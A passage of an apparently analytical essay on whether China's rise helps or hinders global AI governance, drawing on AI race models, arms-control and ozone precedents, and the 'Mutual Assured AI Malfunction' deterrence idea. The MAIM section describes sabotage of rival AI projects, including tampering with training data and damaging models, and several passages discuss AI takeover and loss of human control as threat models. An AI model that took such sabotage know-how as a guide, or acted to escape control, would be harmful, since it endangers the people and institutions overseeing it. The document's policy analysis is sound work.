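They also give two reasons why hostility may be high. The states may be old enemies. Washington, for example, would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. Or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would seriously harm a state's security. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would reduce the first kind of hostility but do less about the second, which depends on what each government thinks advanced AI can do.

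In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's carelessness can cause one too. This raises the risk, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them. This version is closer to the situation in AI, where Chinese and American companies both release powerful AI models regardless of who is ahead.

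Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, disagree with the older model about how catching up affects risk. In their model, states learn over time how to make a risky technology safer, and each must decide whether to deploy it now or wait. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous, much as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. But if hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it deploys the technology before it understands it, and catching up lowers the shared risk.

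In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead never lowers the risk at a given level of hostility. The models differ in what a laggard gains by catching up. In the older model it gains only speed, which frightens the leader into taking fewer precautions. In the later model it also gains understanding, so it can reach the same performance more safely.

China resembles the case in which the two models give different results. It is a capable laggard, perhaps half a year behind the leader, and the two countries may be very hostile to each other. If they are, then in the later model, keeping China just short of the frontier could be more dangerous than letting it catch up. If they are only moderately hostile, a wider gap is safer in both models. Nobody has measured hostility or decisiveness for the two countries, so choosing between these conclusions is a matter of judgement.

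Stafford and colleagues add that safety research can lead states to deploy a dangerous technology when they would otherwise have waited, because it makes the technology somewhat safer. The earlier deployment offsets part of the research's benefit and sometimes outweighs it.

### Would either government accept inspectors?

The race model also shows why both sides might want an agreement. With hostility of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the second state's is 0.1. If both kept to complete safety, the leader would still win, and both payoffs would be five times higher, at 1 and 0.5. But the second state could break the agreement, cut its safety to just under 0.9, overtake the leader, and raise its payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.9. The leader would therefore be foolish to sign without a way to check that its rival was complying. A hegemon could force a weak state to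 accept inspectors, but China is strong enough to refuse them.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, that neither the US nor the Chinese government can accept an enforceable agreement at present. In their view, the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI companies through a treaty, because it can regulate them at home if it wants to and for now prefers not to regulate them at all. China, they say, cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes.

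The argument that a stronger China would make the United States less willing to join a treaty is weaker than it looks. Washington can use domestic law to restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, so a US government that feared Chinese models would have something to gain from a treaty. The obstacle is that the Trump administration wants to shield the industry, and another administration might not.

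China's objection is probably more durable, because a state will guard secrets of military value whoever leads it. But the objection is to one kind of inspection, and it is not unique to China. American developers also treat their training data and model designs as secret, and have commercial reasons to resist outside checks. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre or measure its electricity use without seeing any model weights. This could reveal a breach of a limit on compute, but not whether a laboratory had tested its model properly, and in the race model each side needs to know the level of safety.

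Much of the deadlock would remain even if China were weak. Chatham House also blames the United Nations' reliance on consensus, American withdrawal from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and the European Union's retreat from strict regulation. Many developing countries want access to AI more than they want rules for it. Governments also lack the staff and computing power to evaluate models themselves. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, while industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion. China's rise did not create this imbalance, though it may add to the pressure for light regulation.

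Chatham House attributes the deadlock to the "present-day political economy of AI" and does not regard it as permanent. It thinks a crisis might make inaction worse than coordination, so it recommends drafting agreements in advance. American officials did this with a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before other countries adopted one in 2016. A crisis might bring the two governments together, but it might also deepen their suspicion if each blamed the other.

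Washington and Beijing have held talks since the paper appeared in March 2026 but have announced no inspections, so the claim about enforceable agreements has held up so far. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects that the focus on Sino-American rivalry hides a good deal of governance already emerging in other forums. In these forums, governments work together to apply AI to shared problems without having to adopt uniform regulation. This cooperation may be useful, but it would not reassure a government worried about the AI systems its rival is training.

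### Distrust and differing values

Some pessimists think China would be a bad partner even in a well-designed agreement. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, made this case before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, urging democracies not to invite China. It argued that Chinese AI regulation serves political control above all, that China still violates commitments it made on joining the WTO, and that Beijing tries to bend international bodies to its own purposes. One of its examples is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. China tried to move decisions on internet standards to this agency because only governments can negotiate there, and it made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted.

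Air Street Press concedes that many of these efforts failed once democracies organised against them. Its charges also concern two separate problems. A broken trade commitment is evidence that China may not keep its word, which is a reason to insist on verification. A preference for state control of the internet is a difference of values that would obstruct common rules on online content, but governments that disagree about censorship can still both want limits on AI systems that could escape human control.

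In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott presents a more hopeful view, based on a paper by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues from Cambridge and Beijing. They argue that the two countries share some values, since official documents in both appeal to ideas such as privacy and fairness. They attribute much of the mistrust to misunderstanding, partly because few Western scholars read Chinese. They also argue that researchers can keep talking when governments cannot, as American and Soviet scientists did during the Cold War.

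A lot of alarm about China's AI ambitions can depend on how a phrase is translated. In English translation, China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming "the world's primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, took this to mean that China would dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, says the aim was to become a global centre, not the only one, though she had an interest in the milder reading.

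Shared vocabulary proves little, however. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for human privacy, dignity and freedom, and Gabbott acknowledges that China's surveillance of minorities falls far short of them. Both governments' enthusiasm for safety deserves similar caution. According to the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, American and Chinese plans for AI both mention its dangers while promoting national technology.

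A difference in how much each government minds a disaster would matter more. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind more than autocracies, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. On that assumption, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. Air Street Press offers some support for the assumption, citing China's suppression of early warnings about Covid-19 and its four-month cover-up of the 2002 SARS outbreak. But a government can hide a disaster and still mind it, and one that fears for its own survival may dread a large disaster.

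Chatham House's argument about values depends partly on agreement about facts. Governments cannot agree on limits without a shared assessment of the risk, and cannot enforce them while they dispute what counts as compliance. But its main evidence is falling trust in media, government and science within democracies, and weakening common principles between the United States and Europe. China's rise can hardly be the main cause of either. Chatham House also describes Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain arrangement openly based on shared interests instead of democratic solidarity. States can evidently cooperate on that basis, although limiting frontier AI would require far more of two rivals than a supply-chain pact requires of friendly states.

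## Why might a stronger China make global governance more likely?

If China were weak, other governments could write AI rules without it, but those rules would probably last only as long as China stayed weak. A strong China would have to agree to them. Optimists see an advantage in this, because the United States has less to gain from racing a rival it cannot beat, and because two states that could each wreck an agreement may both have reason to keep it. Their argument draws on older work about trade and nuclear weapons, and applies to AI only under fairly narrow conditions.

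### Rules without a hegemon

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal disputed the theory that common rules need one dominant state. He pointed out that the theory assumes international rules are a public good and that states cannot act together to provide them. The first assumption limits which issues the theory can cover. Snidal thought the second was probably false, in which case the theory may be wrong even about the issues it does cover.

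A hegemon will pay for a public good alone if its own gain is larger than the whole cost. Without a hegemon, a few states can still provide the good if their combined gains exceed the cost and each knows that the others will stop paying if it does. Suppose that a system for preventing AI disasters costs 10 a year and is worth 12 to the United States and 4 to China, so the United States pays for all of it. If power shifts until the system is worth 8 to each country, neither will pay 10 alone, and hegemonic stability theory predicts that the system will collapse. But the two countries could each pay 5 and come out 3 ahead. Neither could profit by dropping out, because the other would not carry on alone. The threat to stop paying would not work in Kindleberger's world of small countries.

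Snidal argued that a hegemon's decline may leave states better off as a group and divide the benefits more fairly. A hegemon that provides a public good alone provides only as much as suits it. In what Snidal calls the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory, the hegemon also makes weaker states contribute.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but they thought his defence of the claim was ill-founded and built a different model to support it. Joanne Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that critics of the hegemonic theory had overstated their case.

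An AI agreement has to include every country able to build the systems it prohibits, because any such country left out could build them. Trade and finance mostly lack this difficulty. For example, a lender of last resort can still end a panic if a country contributes nothing to it. At present, the group needed for an AI agreement probably includes only the United States and China. Each member must also value the result more than its share of the burden, and a government that doubts AI is dangerous will not give up much to prevent the danger.

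### Rivals that cannot win

A state that expects to win an arms race has little reason to accept limits. It may change its mind once it sees that its rival will match every step, because further spending then brings no advantage, while a limit saves money and lowers the risk of war. The standard example of this parity argument is arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) interpret the treaty as a deliberate choice to remain vulnerable. A country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might dare to strike first, so both countries were safer without that ability.

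This kind of parity required only that neither country could disarm the other, even if their arsenals were unequal. By the same standard, China would only have to stay close enough to the best American models to deny the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Near-equality is dangerous in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but only because somebody is certain to win and even a tiny lead decides who. The parity argument assumes instead that nobody can win.

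*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to think that this assumption may hold even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. A state might need to be 15 steps ahead, rather than one, before its advantage became decisive, and followers can close gaps by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. On a commonly used five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to have reached only level two or three, and stopping the most capable governments would take level five. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a very capable AI would need time to manufacture.

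Hendrycks and colleagues think winning the race would bring a much larger advantage. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In their example, AI systems that did all AI research ten times faster than humans would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a lead of a few months could become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage. This gives a cautious government good reason not to race, but it will not deter a government that trusts its own engineers to keep the AI under control.

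Even if parity would encourage agreement, governments have to be able to recognise it. They could count missile silos by satellite, but outsiders can test only the AI models that companies release, which may not be their best. China is fairly close to the United States in models but far behind in computing power, which is easier to observe because large data centres can be seen from space. American negotiators would therefore see either a lead to protect or one that was nearly gone, depending on which measure they used.

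AI parity is probably also less stable than nuclear parity. Once a country has enough warheads to retaliate after any attack, a few hundred more on the other side make little difference. Nobody knows of a similar point in AI beyond which a lead stops mattering, and China's lag has already varied widely. An agreement that suited both countries when they signed it might suit only one of them a year later. Copying and theft tend to narrow the gap, but a treaty could not easily rely on them because the leader will try to stop them.

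### When restraint pays

The danger of the technology can strongly affect whether states race to develop it, as a small example shows. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. But if either state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with −20.

A state that races alone can therefore expect

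10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

and holding back is the better reply to a restrained rival if

6 > 10 − 30p, which means p > 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

Below 13 per cent, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Above 13 per cent, they face a stag hunt, in which each does better by holding back if the other does, but still does better by racing if the other races.

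However, a state still does better to race if its rival is racing. Its expected payoff is −20p if it holds back and 3(1 − p) − 20p if it races, so racing is better by 3(1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. A stag hunt can therefore end in either mutual restraint or mutual racing, and each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back.

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
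|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 7 | −2 | 0.7 | No level is enough |
| 15% | 6 | 5.5 | −3 | −0.45 | 84% |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | −4 | −1.6 | 55% |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | −6 | −3.9 | 30% |

If both states put the risk from AI at 15 per cent, each must be 84 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Promises alone are unlikely to make Washington or Beijing that sure, but inspections might. At 30 per cent, it makes sense for each to hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Fear of the technology can therefore partly replace trust, but both governments have to feel it. If one of them puts the risk at 5 per cent, it will race, and the other, knowing this, will race too, however worried it is.

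Governments might tolerate surprisingly large risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of losing control above 10 per cent to avoid falling behind. The states in the example accept such a risk whenever p is between 10 and 13 per cent.

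China's rise changes what each country can gain by racing alone. If a strong China could quickly catch up with any American breakthrough, racing alone might be worth only 7 to the United States instead of 10. The United States would then prefer mutual restraint at any risk above 4 per cent. This is the simplest form of the optimist's argument. But the same growth also makes racing more attractive to China. A weak China that could expect only 5 from racing alone would never break a pact worth 6. If it could expect 10, it would be tempted to break the pact at any risk below 13 per cent. China's rise therefore makes global governance more likely only if it reduces the American temptation to race without creating an equally strong one in China.

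Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument using a prisoner's dilemma. At first, each state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1, because a race would increase several risks, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and preventive war. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

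The result is weaker than it sounds because, in the third table, racing is as good for a state as restraint if its rival is restrained, and better if its rival races. Racing therefore never leaves a state worse off than restraint would. The danger that a single racer creates, which these figures leave out, would break the tie in favour of restraint. So would a small extra benefit from cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation brings such benefits. They also warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, and the same applies to the 13 per cent in the example above.

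They leave open whether a state should race when its rival is certain to, partly because human extinction might be far worse than defeat. The answer also depends on how much a second racer increases the risk. In the example, the risk is the same with one racer or two. But if one racer created a 20 per cent risk and a second raised it above about 30 per cent, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival was already racing.

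### How many countries have to agree

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could remove this option. He imagines an agreement that bans training runs using more than a set amount of computing power. States would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let other states check all of this.

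Barnett thinks such a regime could rest on an agreement between the United States and China, because they are the main developers of AI and the dominant powers. Each could bring in its allies. Establishing the regime would be harder if more countries learned to build frontier AI or if fewer sided clearly with either power, and impossible if the United States and China went to war. As an example of cooperation despite distrust, he points to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites.

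A China strong enough to lead a group of countries could bring them into an agreement, and if it controls its companies, it could make those companies comply. But Barnett's argument applies best to a world with only two strong powers, and the forces that made China strong may also strengthen other countries.

Chips are the greatest difficulty for the optimist's argument. Even if China's progress in models made global governance more likely, its independence in chips would make governance harder. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks this concentration helps governance because inspectors would have few places to watch. A separate Chinese supply chain would reduce that advantage. While China depends on foreign chips, other governments can roughly estimate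 how many it has from the makers' sales records. If China made its own, they would need Beijing's permission to count them inside the country.

Two supply chains are still few enough to monitor if both governments want to. Barnett also thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. He wants governments to use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated, at least until a country looks likely to accept verification. But those controls are a major Chinese grievance and give Beijing a strong reason to build its own industry. They may preserve the conditions for an agreement but make China, a necessary partner, less willing to sign one.

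A limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end. No inspector could find every cluster of 28 chips. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long such a limit would work.

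Trained models spread even more easily than chips. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and its developer cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. China's promotion of open-source AI may win it support that would be useful in a negotiation, but if the policy continued until open models became dangerous, an agreement could restrain little.

### A world authority in the long run

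Some theorists expect common rules whatever today's governments want, because they think the world is moving towards a single authority. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence will eventually form. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2008) describes such ideas as returning to the mainstream of international relations.

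Wendt's argument combines two forces. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and they will fight for this. Competition between states also makes weapons more destructive, so fighting does more harm. He describes five stages, and in each of the first four an unsolved problem pushes states towards the next.

1. In a system of states, countries treat each other as enemies without rights. The strong conquer the weak, and equals exhaust each other until they accept each other's existence.
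2. In a society of states, countries respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, which become more costly and which their citizens do not want to die in.
3. In a world society, countries settle disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help the victim of an aggressor.
4. Under collective security, countries defend one another, but any of them can withdraw and rearm.
5. In a world state, countries give up the right to make war, and a common authority enforces everyone's recognition of everyone else.

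Great powers are the main obstacle to a world state, because they already enjoy most of the benefits and would lose their freedom of action. Wendt expects them to give way as small states and armed groups acquire more destructive weapons, and as middle-sized states join together into new great powers that can balance the old ones. China became a great power by growing rather than by merging with other states, but its rise similarly makes it harder for the United States to act alone. However, China also gains the ability to act alone, so it becomes another state with a great deal to give up. In Wendt's theory, then, a strong China may hasten or delay the world state, which he guessed would form within 100 years, but would not prevent it.

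The theory is hard to test because Wendt allows for any number of reversals and sets no timetable, so no failed negotiation could count against it. In a reply, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objected to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, arguing that very little except death is beyond human choice. Wendt does leave room for choice about the route and the speed. If Shannon is right, China's decisions could also affect whether a world state ever forms.

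Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is broader, since a singleton need not be a state. He bases it partly on the historical progression from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and then international organisations. A singleton could form if one group gained a decisive technological lead, or if support for a singleton gradually grew because other ways of solving global problems had failed. A catastrophe could make that support grow faster, and Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

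China's rise is more likely to change how a singleton forms than to prevent one. A strong China makes the United States less likely to create a singleton through a technological lead, and makes any attempt to create one by force more dangerous. Bostrom warns about using force where opponents have significant power. But China could also win such a lead itself, and its strength does little to prevent a singleton that emerges from gradual agreement or from the shock of a disaster.

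Wendt and Bostrom disagree about what would follow a conquest. Wendt thinks a despotic world state could not last, because people denied recognition would eventually break away. Bostrom thinks surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress all internal challenges permanently. He also warns that if a singleton went bad, there would be no other states to offer an example, refuge or rescue. If he is right, a strong China could benefit even people who want a world authority, because it would leave more time to create one by consent.

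### Order through the threat of sabotage

Two strong powers might also restrain each other without agreeing on any rules. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to build a superintelligence endangers its rivals, because success would leave them at its mercy and a loss of control could kill everyone. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is complete, and a government that expects this will not start.

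The possible attacks range from covert to openly violent. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with training data or damage the model so subtly that the failure looked like bad luck. If this was not enough, a government could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at it, or threaten something else its rival valued. These attacks are difficult to defend against. Building a data centre underground, for example, would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

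Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on the strength of both sides. The United States could ignore threats from a country that couldn't penetrate its laboratories or survive retaliation, but it cannot ignore China. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that it only requires each government to recognise the situation, without lengthy treaty negotiations. They are much less hopeful about a voluntary halt, because armies want the abilities that would trigger one and neither side could verify the other's compliance.

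Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are otherwise open to deterrence, doubt that MAIM would last or stay peaceful. Sabotage can stop a large training run, but it can't stop researchers from finding better methods, and in time nobody may need a large data centre to go beyond today's frontier. Companies will also improve their defences against hacking. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would remain, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there. MAIM also requires both sides to expect such attacks in advance. A government that did not expect an attack would not hold back, and would treat the attack as an act of war.

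This last objection is the most serious. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but no obvious sign distinguishes a bid for superintelligence from work on the next commercial model. Each government would need to know what the other would not tolerate, and telling each other would take something close to a negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, to place data centres far from cities, and to reach formal understandings that data centres will not be fortified. They also suggest that the threat of attack would give each side the leverage to demand inspections, which could spare data centres that only run consumer services from attack.

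With these additions, MAIM begins to resemble the governance it was meant to replace, though states would accept inspections under threat instead of by consent. Barnett argues that a treaty would likewise need credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases, or states would have little to fear from breaking it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a less demanding form of cooperation. The United States and China both have reason to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, as nuclear powers have done with uranium, and they could do so without limiting their own development. China's rise makes its participation more important, because American controls would achieve little if Chinese suppliers sold to the same customers. Such an agreement might be easier to reach because most of the restrictions would fall on other people.

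## What happened with nuclear weapons, ozone, climate and the internet?

As China grew stronger, its leaders had to decide several times whether to accept new international rules. They refused limits on the size of their nuclear arsenal when China was weak and when it was strong. They joined the ozone treaty after richer countries agreed to help pay for it, and accepted a climate agreement in 2015 after resisting a stricter one in 2009. In 2012 they signed a telecommunications treaty that the United States rejected.

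### Nuclear weapons

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. China had not yet tested a bomb, so joining the agreement would have made it harder to become a nuclear power. China proposed instead that all countries ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, according to *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

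China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, called the test ban "a big fraud" meant to preserve the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers. It promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first. It also made an early version of the optimist's argument, predicting that once other countries had the bomb, the nuclear powers would be less haughty and a complete ban would be more likely. Six decades later, nine countries have nuclear weapons and none of the original powers has given them up.

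The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of China. It banned the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but let the five that had already tested them, including China, keep theirs. China would have given up only the freedom to help others build a bomb, yet it stayed out for 24 years. According to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*, China's declared policy in the 1960s was to support the spread of nuclear weapons in order to break the superpowers' hegemony, and in the 1980s it directly helped Pakistan's weapons programme. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) attributes the early hostility to China's opposition to American and Soviet dominance and its wish to side with the Third World.

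In August 1991 Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister that China had decided "in principle" to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reports that France had announced the same intention earlier that year and that about 135 countries had already signed. If China had stayed out, it would soon have been the only acknowledged nuclear power outside the treaty. It joined in March 1992.

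Scholars explain the change differently. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, link it to a campaign to repair China's reputation after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Medeiros's book *Reluctant Restraint*, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, says American diplomacy played a large part in persuading Beijing that proliferation was dangerous. Zhan emphasises China's rising status after the Cold War, which made arms control a useful way to deal with other major powers. All three explanations may be partly right, but only Zhan's gives China's rise a central role.

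Signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 was a greater sacrifice, because China had carried out far fewer tests than the United States or the Soviet Union and its weapons scientists wanted more. Gill and Medeiros describe this as the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. They think international pressure was one of the main causes. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing during the negotiations. Japan had suspended grant aid in protest, and three Central Asian countries near the test site had complained. China tested for the last time that July and said it was stopping partly in response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. Japan restored the grants the following year.

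This is the best evidence in the nuclear record that other countries can persuade China to accept a limit that requires a significant sacrifice. But neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force.

China has never agreed to limit the number of its nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, according to Gill and Medeiros, it said it would consider joining talks once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988 its condition was "drastic" or "substantial" cuts. In July 2020, when Trump was pressing for a three-way agreement with Russia and China, a senior Chinese diplomat said China would be "happy" to take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to the size of China's. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020) put China's stockpile at about 320 warheads, so the United States would have had to eliminate more than 4,500.

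Some experts thought Beijing could have answered differently. In the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*, Li Bin of Tsinghua University suggests that China consider a treaty that counts whole arsenals instead of only deployed weapons, because this would show that Russia and the United States were serious about disarmament. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that China missed a chance to lead on arms control and explain its comparatively reserved nuclear policy.

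*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has about 620 warheads. The figure is uncertain because, to match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600, Kristensen and colleagues have to assume that China has produced up to 160 warheads for new missile silos. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have over 800 by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the present expansion will bring parity with the United States. Even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile.

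American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by the Global Times. The declaration set no limits or timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said afterwards that a limit would be "very hard" to negotiate, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

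China's refusal probably comes from an unwillingness to accept a limit that keeps it behind. Its growing strength cannot be the cause, because the refusal began when its arsenal was small. The nuclear expert Tong Zhao, cited by Semafor, holds a view that fits this explanation. He thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that perceived Chinese weakness was encouraging the United States to be more assertive. This explanation also means that the refusals are weak evidence of what China would do at parity, which it has never reached.

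The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* discusses a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three countries. China might accept this because it is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loads all its launchers, but the ceiling could be unstable without formal verification.

A freeze on computing power would leave China about as far behind the United States as a freeze on warheads would. China has 620 warheads and the United States has roughly 3,700 in its stockpile, which gives China about 14 per cent of the combined total. That is within the range of estimates for China's share of the two countries' AI compute. Beijing would probably find a freeze on compute even less attractive, because a small arsenal can at least deter an attack.

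### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to reduce their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. China used little of these chemicals per person but was beginning to make refrigerators for a very large population. If it had stayed outside the treaty, it could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere. But joining required it to abandon a cheap technology just as its households were starting to benefit.

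The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply but no dedicated fund, and China did not join. In 1990 the members agreed in London to create a Multilateral Fund, funded by richer countries, and to help developing countries obtain substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the following year, and India, which had made similar demands, joined the year after.

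The timing is good evidence that the fund's money mattered, but the London amendment also tightened the rules on trade with countries outside the protocol, according to ECOLEX, a database of environmental law. The stricter rules gave China another reason to join, and the dates cannot show which reason mattered more.

China has since eliminated 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the total reduction by developing countries, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024). It also took on new obligations in 2021 by accepting the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, according to Climate Cooperation China. The United States ratified the amendment a year later.

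Compliance was not perfect, however. Developing countries had to stop producing CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, by 2010. From 2013, worldwide emissions unexpectedly rose. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to China without needing access to Chinese factories.

The researchers started with air measurements from several continents. Stations outside Asia recorded levels consistent with falling emissions in their regions. After 2012, however, stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan detected growing spikes when polluted air passed over them. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the air had moved and work out where the gas had come from. As they explained in Dialogue Earth, these simulations pointed to a major change over eastern China.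 Annual emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly because of increases around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the estimated global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

The measurements showed that gas had escaped but could not identify the factories. Some CFC-11 leaks for decades from old foam and cooling equipment, but the increase was large enough that new, unreported production was the probable cause. In *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes its own inquiry in China the year before, which had found widespread illegal use of the gas by foam makers in the same area.

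Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before 2013. Verification therefore worked, but it took six years from the start of the rise for a study to locate the main source. The Conversation (2019) cited gaps in the monitoring network as a reason to expand it. Nothing in this evidence suggests that Beijing ordered the violation. The offenders seem to have been manufacturers looking for a cheaper material, so even a government that wants to comply with a treaty may need outside monitors to learn what its own companies are doing.

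### Climate

Limits on greenhouse gases threatened far more of China's economy than the ozone rules did, because most of its industry and electricity depended on coal. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for developed countries, so China, classed as a developing country, had none. By about 2006 China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, and the US government was unwilling to accept obligations that did not apply to China.

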